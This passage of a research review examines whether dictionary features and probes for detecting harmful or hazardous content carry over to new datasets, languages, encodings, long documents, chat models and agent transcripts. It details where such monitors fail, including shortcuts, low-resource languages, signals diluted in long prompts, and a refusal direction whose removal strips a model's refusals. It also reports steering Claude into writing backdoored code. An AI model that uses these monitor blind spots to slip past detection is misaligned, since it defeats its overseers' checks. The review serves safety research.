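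Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained a classifier on all but one of 18 collections of malicious and harmless prompts, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each collection, counting two very similar collections as one. For Llama 3.1 8B, a linear probe had an AUROC of 0.996 when the training and test prompts came from the same collections. With whole collections held out, it scored 0.912, and a probe on a dictionary's features scored 0.838. The dictionary came from an earlier layer than the linear probe, but that probably doesn't explain the lower score, because linear probes did slightly better in the earlier layer.

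Much of the problem was that the classifiers had learned to recognise which collection a prompt came from. Six collections contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so anything that identified the collection also revealed the label. For instance, if all the emails came from a harmless collection, a feature that responds to email layout would look like evidence of harmlessness. Fomin found that collections were easier to identify from dictionary features than from raw activations, with classifier accuracies of 96.6% and 89% respectively.

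To identify the features responsible, Fomin checked how much each feature's weight depended on a single collection. If $w_j$ is the weight of feature $j$ in the full classifier and $w_j^{(-i)}$ is its weight when collection $i$ is left out, its retention is

$$r_j = \min_i \frac{w_j^{(-i)}}{w_j}$$

If a feature's weight is 2 in the full classifier but 0.2 without one of the collections, its retention is 0.1, so nearly all its apparent value came from that collection. By this test, between 28% and 44% of the top features were shortcuts. Standard remedies, such as giving some examples more weight in training, did not close the gap.

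The same could happen with a hazard corpus. An auditor who compared WMDP's exam questions with ordinary web pages might well select a feature for multiple-choice layout. That feature would separate the two almost perfectly but fail to detect the same facts in a paper. Comparing the biology forget papers with the retain papers would be safer, because both sets are scientific articles.

### The sparse-probing benchmark

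Kantamneni and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 113 datasets and five standard kinds of classifier. They tested the effect of shifted data on the eight altered tasks described in the first section, with 300 altered test examples each. On these tasks, they compared a sparse probe, built from one dictionary of about 131,000 features, with logistic regression on the raw activations. The sparse probe's performance often dropped more under the shift, and logistic regression did better overall.

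They examined the same kind of shift more closely on three tasks where the sparse probe did badly. The probe might have relied on irrelevant features, or the relevant features might not have worked on the shifted data. To find out which, they took the eight best features for each task and had a language model rank the features' written descriptions by relevance. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised the AUROC by 0.024 for detecting the phrase "living room" and by 0.052 for judging whether a sentence answers a question, but it didn't help in identifying politicians.

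These gains were much smaller than the losses from the shift. Kantamneni and colleagues concluded that the main problem was the relevant features themselves, such as the "living room" feature, which did not fire on French. Fomin found many more shortcuts, but he switched to different collections, each with its own formatting and topics, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues altered examples from the same dataset. An auditor moving from a hazard corpus to real traffic could face both problems.

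Features also helped little in the benchmark's other tests. When the researchers added sparse probes to the standard classifiers and chose whichever method did best on validation data, the final score did not improve on average, even with very few training examples or very uneven classes. Sparse probes did no better than logistic regression when some training labels were wrong.

Most of these probes use only the last token of a text. With that restriction, sparse probes beat the standard methods on 2.2% of datasets. When the researchers took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text, the figure rose to 19.6% on a sample of 60 datasets. It dropped to 8.7% once the standard methods could also use all the tokens, so part of the features' apparent advantage had come from using more of the text.

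### What sparse probing tests

The DeepMind results started an argument about whether experiments like these measure the quality of a dictionary. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, replied that a sparse probe might not generalise much better than an ordinary one even if the dictionary were perfect. In his view, the experiments tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on only a few sensible concepts, which could be false for reasons unrelated to dictionaries.

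Suppose a perfect dictionary has one feature for chemistry and another for the wish to cause harm. If every harmful prompt in the training set is about chemistry and none of the harmless ones is, both features separate the classes perfectly, so a sparse probe may use only the chemistry feature. That probe will miss a harmful request about computers, even though the dictionary contains a feature that would detect it.

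Neel Nanda, who worked on both the DeepMind study and the benchmark, answered that dictionaries ought to help with tasks people care about, such as detecting harmful intent. He would have accepted a result slightly below the linear probe's, but he argued that a clear gap "implies failure to find the right concepts", either because harmful intent is not a real concept in the model or because the dictionaries are poor. He added that his doubts also came from other failed applications and from dictionaries' known faults, such as absorption and low sensitivity.

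Marks accepted that poor reconstruction and unclear features count against dictionaries specifically. But he thought losing to a simple classifier should lower confidence in interpretability methods generally, since a probe used only to classify text explains nothing about the model. Kantamneni and colleagues had similarly conceded in their paper that even the model's true concepts might give a probe only a mild advantage.

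Marks's objection is convincing for the sparse probe, and the answerability study supports it, because good features existed there but selecting features with the labels did not find them. The objection is weaker against the reconstruction result, because that probe could use everything the dictionary had kept and still did worse on new data. The distinction matters less to an auditor, since a badly chosen feature and a badly learned one both fail to activate when they should.

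Marks proposed a fairer test, in which people read the features' descriptions and decide which ones a classifier may use. The benchmark pruned features in a similar way, with a language model as the judge, but this helped only a little. Marks and other researchers had more success earlier, when they removed gender features from a classifier that identified professions from biographies. Muhamed and colleagues used the same task to test their dictionaries. But Marks acknowledged that deleting gendered words from the text also works well on that task, so it may have been easy.

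### Results that favour features

The clearest success comes from a commercial project. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a system that finds personal data (names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses) in messages to an AI agent run by Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, so that Rakuten can remove it. For privacy reasons, the developers could train the system only on messages written by a language model, but it had to work on real messages in English and Japanese.

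They ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and trained classifiers on either the raw activations or the features of a dictionary. Both kinds did well on synthetic messages. On real messages, the feature-based classifiers found considerably more of the personal data than the activation-based ones, including a more elaborate one that can combine information from several tokens. Rakuten deployed the feature-based version.

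Goodfire sells interpretability services, so it has an interest in the outcome, but it also reports less favourable results. A small language model fine-tuned for the task matched the features at marking the exact extent of each item and was better at finding at least half of it. Features did not beat raw activations on English-only synthetic messages, but they did in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. However, the Japanese test used a different dictionary and a different version of the model.

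Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. The change from synthetic to real messages may have been larger than the shifts in other studies. The task was to label individual tokens, not whole prompts, and much of the text was Japanese. The dictionary was also smaller, with eight features for each number in the activation, while earlier studies mostly had 32. Goodfire expects larger dictionaries to split concepts more finely and so transfer less well from a small training set. That fits the finding that sensitivity falls as dictionaries grow, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that size made little difference to their probes on familiar data.

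The result is evidence that features can generalise to a new dataset better than probes, but the task differs considerably from auditing for hazardous knowledge. A phone number is easy to recognise from a few tokens, while knowledge of a dangerous procedure may be spread over pages. The classifier also combined many features, so it could still work if a few did not activate. A closer parallel is Anthropic's test of classifiers on human-written bioweapons prompts, which the next section covers.

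Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, also combined many features. They added up each feature's values over all the tokens in a text, recorded a 1 if the total was above 1 and a 0 otherwise, and fitted logistic regression to the full list. On safety tasks such as detecting harmful prompts and toxic language, this beat both a probe on the model's activations and a classifier based on word counts. But the probe used only the last token, while the features covered the whole text, and the benchmark had shown how much such a difference can inflate the features' advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues got worse results when they reduced features to ones and zeros in their own tests.

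Single features occasionally do better than probes too. One dataset in the benchmark contains sentences labeled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and many of the labels are wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that fires on ungrammatical text and compared it with a probe trained on the faulty labels, using a majority vote of three language models as the correct answer. The two were about equally accurate across all sentences, but the feature was considerably more accurate on the mislabeled ones, probably because a single feature can't easily fit mistakes in the training labels.

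Features may also help when an auditor has no dangerous examples to build a detector from. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe text and flag whatever looks different. Giving one such detector dictionary features instead of raw activations raised its average AUROC from 0.692 to 0.806 on models with at least eight billion parameters. The paper attributes the gain to the fact that safe texts on different subjects activate different small sets of features, which makes unusual text easier to detect. It does not claim that features represent concepts well in general. The detector is still far from reliable, and it can flag text that is unusual but harmless.

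## Other languages and encodings

The closest published test of whether hazard features carry over to other kinds of text is a short 2024 note from Anthropic, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues built classifiers that separate harmful from harmless prompts about bioweapons, then tried them on prompts in other languages and encodings. Features did better than raw activations on those prompts, but not on prompts that people had written.

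### The bioweapons classifiers

The researchers trained dictionaries on the middle layer of two models, Claude 3 Sonnet and a smaller model with 18 layers. They added extra biology text to the training mixture, as in the September 2024 note on feature coverage. They then fitted logistic regression to synthetic prompts, using either the dictionary's features or the raw activations. The feature classifiers had an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to zero. The raw-activation classifiers had an L2 penalty, which shrinks the weights but rarely makes any of them zero.

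One synthetic test set contained prompts from another synthetic set, translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into encodings such as base64, which represents any data as letters, digits and a few symbols. On this set, classifiers using features from a dictionary trained on a 90% biology mix had an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for classifiers using raw activations. The gap was larger than on the original prompts.

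Most of the studies in the previous section used general dictionaries and changed only the labelled text. Here the dictionary was narrow as well, so the result is much closer to an auditor's situation. The remaining 10% of the mixture may still have included text in many languages, so the dictionary may have been trained on some Korean, even if little of it was about biology.

The note also gives an example of a smaller change, in which a question about the long-term complications of pneumonia is written once in ordinary English and once in text-message shorthand. The raw-activation classifier gave the two versions different labels, while the feature classifier labeled both harmless.

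The 0.96 covers all the languages and encodings together, so the classifier could have failed on one of them. If a classifier ranked prompts perfectly in nine languages and no better than chance in a tenth, its average AUROC would still be 0.95. The classifier also combined many features, so an auditor can't tell from the 0.96 whether any particular feature fired on the Korean prompts.

Bricken and colleagues came closer to monitoring a few features when they trained decision trees, which classify a prompt through a short series of yes-or-no tests. In a simplified tree with three features, the cut-offs were all close to zero, so each test effectively checked whether a feature had fired. The trees were easy to understand but less accurate than logistic regression. Trees built on features did better than trees built on raw activations.

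### What the result depends on

The translated prompts were still synthetic, and the features did worse on human-written text. For Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features on the human-written test set. Adding more biology text to the dictionary's training mixture improved the feature classifiers on every test set except the human-written one. This is a serious limitation because auditors mostly care about human-written prompts.

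The method of combining tokens also mattered. With max-pooling, which takes each feature's highest value anywhere in the prompt, the features beat raw activations on every synthetic set. On the human-written set, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling. The researchers weren't sure why, but suggested that max-pooling may have caused the classifier to overfit to the synthetic data, because it produces about 100 times as many active features per prompt as using the last token.

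Chat tags mark whether the human or the assistant is speaking, and adding them to the classifier's data improved the feature classifiers' performance. The text used for the dictionary and the classifier should include these tags if the language model's training text did, and omit them otherwise. A hazard corpus of journal articles has no chat tags, so features chosen on it could work less well on real conversations for this reason alone.

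The researchers also found that the classifiers relied on a misleading feature that fired on instructions about academic formatting. These instructions were more common in the harmless synthetic prompts, so the classifiers associated them with harmlessness. As a result, both the feature classifiers and the raw-activation classifiers could misclassify harmful prompts.

The formatting feature fired on 10–15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, including the translated one, and mostly on harmless prompts. Removing it and retraining lowered performance on those sets but made no difference on the human-written set. So part of the 0.96 came from a formatting artefact in the synthetic data that persisted after translation. This is good evidence that a feature can work across languages, but a feature that generalises well can still be detecting something other than hazard knowledge.

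The dictionary had also left out useful information. A classifier trained on only the residual, the part of each activation that the dictionary failed to rebuild, did about as well as one trained on the features. Where the features had done worse than raw activations, adding the residual closed the gap. The researchers did not investigate further, but they suspect that the L1 penalty makes features fire too weakly, which leaves traces of each concept in the residual.

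Anthropic asked readers to treat both the note and the one on feature coverage as preliminary. Bricken and colleagues call raw activations a strong baseline that may be preferable when accuracy matters most.

### Why translation may be an easy change

These dictionaries take activations from the middle of the model as input, after many layers of processing. By then the model may represent a Korean sentence much like its English equivalent, so features learned from English would fire on both. Similarly, a model that has learned to read base64 could represent encoded text much like the plain text.

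If so, raw activations should transfer well too, and 0.90 is a decent score. The features may have done better because activations also carry information about the language itself. In a toy example, each activation has two numbers, one for hazard and one for how far the text is from ordinary English. The hazard number is 2 for harmful prompts and 0 for harmless ones. The raw classifier has learned to subtract half of the second number from the first because of some accident in the English training prompts. The second number is 1 for every Korean prompt and 6 for every base64 prompt.

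| Prompt | Hazard | Distance from English | Raw classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korean, harmful | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Korean, harmless | 0 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Base64, harmful | 2 | 6 | −1 |
| Base64, harmless | 0 | 6 | −3 |

The raw classifier ranks the prompts correctly within each group, but it ranks the harmful base64 prompt below the harmless Korean one. It therefore orders three of the four pairs of harmful and harmless prompts correctly, which gives an AUROC of 0.75 on the mixed set. A classifier that used only a hazard feature would order all four correctly. The L1 penalty favors such a classifier because it removes features that add little in training. This explanation is speculative, but it would fit the wider gap on the translated set.

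Results on translated text would then be a poor predictor of results on harder changes, such as from a paper to a program or an agent's log. A French translation keeps the paper's facts in the same order, but those facts may never be written out in a program or log.

### Features that respond in several languages

Several studies have tested whether features are shared between languages. Templeton and colleagues ran their Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Russian, Vietnamese and Greek, after removing any English in parentheses. It was the most active feature on average in all six languages. Some of the sentences, such as the Korean one, spell out the sound of the English name, but the Russian and Vietnamese ones translate its meaning, so the feature wasn't responding only to a familiar sound. The test was basic,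 though, and covered only one very famous landmark.

Other features respond to a text's language rather than its subject. Andrylie, Rahmanisa and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, found many features specific to one language, mostly in the middle to late layers, as well as language-independent features. The language-specific features identified a text's language about as well as fastText, a standard language-identification tool. An auditor who chose features by comparing English hazard papers with multilingual web text could mistakenly pick a feature that detects English.

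Serbian offers an unusually clean test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and software can convert text between them without changing the words. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) wrote 30 sentences in both alphabets, with a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence for each. The two versions of a sentence have no tokens in common. Karne ran the sentences through five Gemma 3 models and recorded which Gemma Scope 2 features were active on the last token.

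The study measures overlap with Jaccard similarity, the number of features active in both sentences divided by the number active in either. The same sentence in the two alphabets scored 0.58 on average, and unrelated sentences in different alphabets scored 0.28. If each sentence activated 100 features, the pair would share about 73 in the first case and 44 in the second. Paraphrases in the same alphabet scored about 0.54, so changing a few words altered the active features slightly more than switching alphabets did.

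For identical sentences, the overlap between features active in the two alphabets rose with model size, from 0.50 in the smallest model to 0.65 in the largest, while overlap between unrelated sentences fell from about 0.42 to 0.21. This is encouraging for audits of large models, but even at 0.65, roughly a fifth of the features active in one alphabet would be inactive in the other, and the study did not identify which ones. The study is also small, and Serbian is a favourable case because both alphabets are in everyday use and the models were probably trained on plenty of text in each.

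Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) reached a less favourable conclusion about romanised text, in which a language such as Hindi is written in Latin letters. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, they identified the features most strongly associated with each language in its usual script and in romanised text. The Jaccard similarity between the two sets was mostly below 0.3, and the romanised sets had almost nothing in common with the English ones. The split persisted in larger models that understood romanised text better.

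The two results are compatible. Verma and colleagues examined only features that fire mainly on one language, which are the most likely to track its script. Karne counted every active feature, including any that track meaning. A feature for a disease might therefore fire on romanised Hindi even though the features specific to Hindi do not. This is a guess, because neither study tested features for particular subjects.

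### Safety features differ more between languages

The features that matter most for a safety-related concept often differ between languages. In *When Safety Speaks a Language*, Upadhyaya and Sikdar (2026) translated a set of potentially harmful questions about technology into seven languages and gave them to three models. In each language and layer, they picked the five features that best predicted a harmful answer and the five that best predicted a harmless one, then counted how many of these features each pair of languages shared.

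Languages shared almost none of these features in the early layers and more in the middle ones. In the middle layers of Gemma 2 9B, German and Chinese had an overlap of 0.43 for the harmless-answer features, equivalent to sharing three of the five. In the late layers, the overlap varied by model. Arabic and Russian had an overlap of 0.52 for the harmful-answer features in Qwen 2.5 7B, while no pair of languages exceeded 0.08 in Llama 3.1 8B.

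In the late layers of all three models, English had the least feature overlap with other languages. Its overlap was at most 0.125 in Qwen, meaning about one feature in five was shared, and at most 0.042 in the other two models. This complicates audits because researchers usually select features with English examples.

English features can still be active in other languages when overlap is low. A feature could fire on every Hindi prompt and still rank sixth in Hindi, just outside the top five. The features were also chosen to predict how the model would answer, and models refuse at different rates in different languages. A feature that tracks a hazardous subject might be shared across more languages than one that tracks the decision to refuse.

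### Training on English and testing elsewhere

Gallifant and colleagues measured transfer directly by training a toxic-language classifier on English features and testing it in other languages. They used general dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B and the method described in the previous section. They compared the English-trained classifier with one trained on each language, and measured the Jaccard similarity between the two classifiers' 20 most important features.

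| Test language | F1, trained on the same language | F1, trained on English | Overlap of top 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.973 | 0.888 | 0.237 |
| Spanish | 0.926 | 0.768 | 0.212 |
| German | 0.945 | 0.710 | 0.098 |
| Chinese | 0.856 | 0.592 | 0.061 |

The losses ranged from about 9 percentage points in Russian to 26 in Chinese. They were smaller in languages that shared more top features with English, though four languages are too few to establish a pattern. Even Russian shared only about 8 of the top 20 features, and Chinese shared about 2. A version of the model trained to follow instructions gave similar results.

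Language may not be the main cause of these losses. Translating the texts into English hardly changed the scores, which were then 0.886 for Russian and 0.593 for Chinese. If the features had failed because the text was in Chinese, translation should have helped. The Chinese texts may contain different kinds of insult from the English ones, or their annotators may have judged toxicity differently. Machine translation could also have removed some of the toxicity, so the comparison doesn't rule out a language effect.

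Features did not have the advantage over raw activations here that they had in Anthropic's note. At the middle of the three layers tested in the base model, the average F1 was 0.794 for features and 0.792 for raw activations, and raw activations did as well or better at the other two layers. Ten features, chosen by the usual difference in averages, reached 0.79 at the latest layer. For toxicity, a small set of features can transfer about as well as the full dictionary, but neither transfers reliably to every language.

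In a small project on a different concept, Wiryadi (2026) tested linear probes for high-stakes conversations on data translated into Indonesian, without retraining the probes. Average AUROC fell only from 0.905 to 0.896 on Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 on Gemma 3 12B. Moving from synthetic training data to more natural conversations reduced performance by 6–13%. Bricken and colleagues' features also worked less well on human-written prompts than on translated ones. Both results suggest that a change of dataset can matter more than a change of language.

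Wiryadi then used dictionaries to look for features that were unusually common in the probes' mistakes. On Llama, some features appeared 10–15% more often in errors than in correct predictions, and they loosely matched topics such as finance and technical infrastructure. The same search on Gemma found nothing useful.

### Languages with little training text

Low-resource languages have little text online, unlike most of the languages above. The model has therefore had fewer chances to connect them with other languages, so a shared representation is less certain. Three studies from 2026 examined how models represent harmful requests in low-resource languages. All three used raw activations, so they show what information a dictionary would have available, but they didn't test whether its features would fire.

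Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, found that a harmfulness direction computed from ten high-resource languages also worked in 13 others, including Korean, Hebrew, Swahili and Amharic. They computed the direction in the same way that other researchers had computed Qwen's refusal direction. It separated harmful from harmless prompts in all 13 languages, with an AUROC above 0.85 in most cases, even where the model usually answered the harmful requests.

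But harmful prompts scored lower in the low-resource languages, so a cut-off chosen on high-resource text often worked badly there, especially for Qwen and Llama. One or two labelled examples of each kind in the new language were often enough to improve the cut-off. A dictionary feature's score could fall in a similar way, leaving it below its threshold on most harmful Swahili prompts.

In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) dispute the claim that the representation survives. They point out that Aziz and colleagues used harmless prompts that look nothing like the harmful ones, so a probe could separate the two using surface cues. Balani and Panda trained probes on English prompts and tested them in nine other languages, once with unrelated harmless prompts and once with harmless prompts worded like harmful requests. The table gives some of the AUROC figures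 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| Test language | Unrelated harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Transfer looks nearly perfect in every language when the harmless prompts are unrelated to the hazardous ones. When the harmless prompts resemble the hazardous ones, transfer stays strong in French but drops almost to chance in Amharic. The pattern was much the same in a second model, Aya Expanse 8B.

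Poor machine translation could explain part of the drop, particularly in Amharic, which had the worst translations. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English and comparing them with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about equally well on this check, yet the probe's AUROC on look-alikes was 0.791 in Telugu and 0.981 in Vietnamese. Tokenization may also contribute, because the models break some languages into many more tokens than others. Qwen used about eight tokens in Telugu for each English word, compared with about one in Mandarin. With only nine languages, Balani and Panda could not separate the effect of tokenization from that of the amount of training text.

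Some of the drop may reflect how well languages align at different layers, because the researchers used the layer where the probe did best in English for each kind of harmless prompt. In Qwen, that was layer 13 for the unrelated prompts and layer 23 for the look-alikes. The broader criticism still seems right, and it also applies to Anthropic's 0.96, which depends on how closely the harmless prompts resembled the harmful ones. The pneumonia question suggests that at least some of those harmless prompts were about biology.

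Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, are more pessimistic still. They studied Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, with native speakers correcting the translations. In each language $\ell$, they subtracted the average activation on safe prompts from the average on harmful ones to get a vector $r_\ell$. They then measured how much of the English vector $r_{en}$ it retained:

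$$\text{retained} = \frac{r_{en} \cdot r_\ell}{r_{en} \cdot r_{en}} \times 100\%$$

If $r_{en}$ is (2, 0) and $r_\ell$ is (0.2, 1.5), the retained share is 0.4 / 4, or 10%. Harmful and safe prompts in the second language still differ considerably, but mostly along a direction perpendicular to the English vector. A feature aligned with the English vector would probably miss this difference, though a probe trained in the second language could detect it.

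The retained share was below 10% in every combination of model and language except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%, and in several it was negative. Changing the wording mattered much less for these models than changing the language. When the native speakers also rewrote the prompts with local expressions and settings, the vectors changed very little, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95 between the literal and rewritten versions.

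A small retained share can still allow good ranking if individual prompts vary little along the English direction. A negative share is harder to reconcile with good ranking. For Swahili in Qwen 2.5, Oppong and colleagues measured about −1%, so harmful prompts scored slightly lower on average than safe ones, whereas Aziz and colleagues found clear separation in that model. The two studies used different prompts, and Aziz and colleagues averaged their direction over ten languages instead of using English alone. If that averaging explains the difference, examples in several languages would be better for choosing features than English examples alone.

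## Code, long documents and agent transcripts

Researchers have tested features on code, long documents and agent transcripts much less than on translated text. Most of the evidence is either single examples or averages over a whole dictionary, and very little of it concerns hazardous knowledge.

### Features shared by code, prose and images

The best-known features that work in both code and prose come from Claude 3 Sonnet. Templeton and colleagues found one for security flaws by fitting a linear classifier to the features' activity on a small set of secure and vulnerable code samples. The feature also fires on images of people getting past security measures. Another feature fires on discussions of backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and on images of hidden cameras and of jewellery with a USB drive inside. The dictionaries' training data contained no images, so the model itself must represent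 the images and the text in similar directions.

Templeton and colleagues supported these labels with two kinds of evidence. They published some of the 20 passages that activate each feature most strongly, and they steered the model by holding a feature at an artificially high value while it wrote. Claude wrote code with memory errors that it otherwise avoided when the security-flaw feature was held at five times its highest observed value, and it wrote a backdoor when the backdoor feature was turned up. This is decent evidence of a link between discussion and code, because a feature that activates on discussions of backdoors also affected the code Claude wrote.

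Neither the strongest examples nor steering measures how often a feature misses insecure code. The 20 strongest examples could be the same whether the feature fired on 5% of insecure code or 95%. Steering shows what the model does when researchers turn the feature on, and the result could be the same even if the feature did not fire on most insecure code. Templeton and colleagues suspect that many features represent different kinds of coding error, in which case each feature would miss most of the errors that the others detect.

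Features that Templeton and colleagues had chosen for Python code partly carried over to Java, which is fairly similar to Python, but not to the less similar Haskell. They expected more abstract features to cover more languages, but the only concrete example they had found was the code-error feature described in the first section.

A feature for addition is more encouraging. It fires on the name of a function that adds numbers, even a meaningless name such as "bar", but not if "bar" multiplies. It also fires when a function adds only by calling another function that does. The feature evidently responds to what the code does rather than the words in it, which is what an auditor looking for a dangerous procedure would want. But addition is a very common and simple operation, while a laboratory procedure is rare and may extend over hundreds of lines. The dictionaries also contained a feature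 for developing biological weapons, but its five published examples are all prose.

### Long documents

Researchers usually train dictionaries on short passages. He, Shu and colleagues (2024) trained *Llama Scope*, a set of 256 public dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, on documents cut to 1,024 tokens, then tested it on 166 documents of 8,192 tokens each. In the last 1,024 tokens, the reconstruction error was 12% higher than on the training data, and the average number of active features had risen from 50 to 55. The error had stopped growing by about that point. He, Shu and colleagues expect that a little fine-tuning on long text would reduce it, but they had not tried this.

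The number of active features could rise because a fixed threshold, set to give 50 active features on average, had replaced the TopK rule after training. More features fired at the end of the long documents, and together they described the text less well. The chemistry dictionary showed both changes on general text, but to a far greater degree. Some of the 12% may also come from the documents themselves, since they were from a different collection than the training text.

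An error of this size says almost nothing about one rare feature. The last 1,024 tokens of 166 documents add up to about 170,000 tokens. Suppose a hazardous concept appears on ten of them, its feature fails every time, and each failure doubles the error on that token. The average error would rise by

$$\frac{10}{170{,}000} \approx 0.006\%$$

The average would therefore not reveal a total failure of the feature. The 12% rise could equally come from small inaccuracies in common features, while the rare feature works well.

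*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, measured detection directly on much longer text. The researchers used short prompts to train probes that recognise requests for help with cyberattacks from the raw activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probes did not use dictionary features, and they were applied to users' prompts, not agent transcripts. For the long test, the researchers hid harmful requests among large amounts of ordinary code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

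| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention within short windows | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

The first probe fails because averaging dilutes the signal. Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 10 and each harmless token scores −1. A prompt with 100 tokens of each kind averages 4.5. If it has 900,000 harmless tokens instead of 100, it averages about −1, almost the same as a prompt with no harmful request.

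The probes in the first two rows learn their directions in the same way and differ only in how they combine the tokens' scores. The second takes the highest value that a running average of the scores reaches anywhere in the prompt. This change cut the misses from 99.1% to 1.7%, so the activations must still have carried the signal in very long prompts. It also caused many more false alarms, because a long prompt gives harmless text more chances to produce one high score.

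An attention probe learns how much weight to give each token, but it still spreads that weight over the whole prompt. Applying attention within windows of ten tokens and taking the highest result gave the best balance. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts did about as well, missing 1.3% of long attacks, but training it took 22 times the resources needed to train on short prompts.

Dictionary features also produce a value for every token, so anyone using them on long text has to combine those values and faces the same trade-off. A feature could fire correctly on the relevant lines and still have a negligible average over the document.

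The windowed probe missed 26% of attacks in conversations that gradually became malicious, even though its training data included such conversations. The request may be spread across several messages, so finding the highest-scoring passage may not be enough to detect it.

### From base models to chat models

Developers make a chat model by further training a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Many public dictionaries come from the base model. He and colleagues tested such dictionaries on 4,000 chat histories run through the chat version of Llama and found no significant loss of quality, except in dictionaries for the final layer. With one middle-layer dictionary, replacing the real activations with the dictionary's copies harmed the chat model's predictions less than the base model's. They caution that this may only mean that prediction on chat text is less sensitive to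 such errors.

But a dictionary can still reconstruct activations well when its individual features change what they fire on. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on the base versions of six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Moving from web text to chat text raised the share of unexplained variance by about 5%, and moving to the chat model's activations added another 2–3%. The Qwen dictionaries lost very little, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's original training data.

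They then ran identical web text through the base and chat versions of each model and picked out the tokens on which the two activations clearly differed (cosine similarity below 0.9). These made up 13–17% of all tokens, depending on the layer. On them, the Jaccard similarity between the features active in the two versions was only 0.1 to 0.5. Each dictionary allows 100 active features per token, so the two versions shared between 18 and 67 of them. The dictionaries could still describe the chat activations, but with different features. Overlap is presumably higher on the remaining tokens, where the activations barely changed.

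Galichin and colleagues studied refusal in more detail in Gemma 2 2B. In both the base and chat versions of the model, they selected the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful instructions compared with harmless ones. Only five features were on both lists. They then combined the features in each list to approximate the chat model's refusal direction, and removed that approximation while the model answered harmful requests. The share of safe answers fell from 100% to about 10% with the chat list, but only to about 70% with the base list.

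Refusal features chosen on the base model would therefore have been mostly the wrong ones for the chat model. Part of the mismatch may come from format, because the researchers read the chat model at the end of its chat template and the base model at a line break after the instruction. Also, chat training adds refusal, whereas a model learns most of its biology earlier, so features for hazardous subjects might change less. The study did not test any. Galichin and colleagues suggest examining tool use next.

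### Agent transcripts

No published study appears to have trained a dictionary on a hazard corpus and tested it on agent transcripts. The closest work uses general dictionaries or linear probes, mostly to detect what an agent is about to do rather than its knowledge of a dangerous subject.

Tatsat and Shater (2026), in *Beyond the Black Box*, used public dictionaries for GPT-OSS 20B and Gemma 3 27B. They trained classifiers on the features to predict, before each step of a recorded task, whether the agent needed to call a tool, such as a search for financial data. About half the steps needed a tool call. The classifiers were right on 75.3% of steps for GPT-OSS and 71.4% for Gemma, but probes on raw activations did better. On a second benchmark, without retraining, the feature classifiers were right 87.7% and 77.7% of the time, and neither features nor raw activations had a consistent advantage.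 The second benchmark may have had a more predictable mix of steps, so the higher figures don't show that features work better on new data.

A second classifier predicted whether the next tool call was low, medium or high risk. Its accuracy was 90.3% for GPT-OSS, but 876 of the 987 test steps were low-risk, so always answering "low" would have scored 88.8%. It found 49 of the 69 high-risk steps. Tatsat and Shater assigned the risk levels using groups of keywords, and high-risk steps included those involving logins. The most useful features for Gemma's risk classifier responded to passwords, usernames and accounts, so they may have detected the vocabulary that defined the category rather than the danger of the action.

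The method also makes a brief signal hard to detect. Tatsat and Shater averaged the activations of the last 32 tokens before applying the dictionary. Because the encoder computes its scores linearly, a feature's score on the averaged activations equals the average of its scores on the individual tokens. If a feature scores 16 on one token and zero on the other 31, its average is 0.5, and it would not fire if its threshold were 2. Averaging is reasonable for judging whether the agent needs a tool, but it could hide a single hazardous line.

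Other researchers have used only probes. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) reports that a probe for whether a tool is needed also worked in new task environments, provided they were in the same category as the training environments. *Polished but Unresolved* (2026) describes probes for a state it calls pressure in agents working on long tasks. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.841 on one new model and 0.921 on a new travel-planning benchmark. These results come from repeating the original analysis in new settings, so they don't establish that a single probe would work in all of them.

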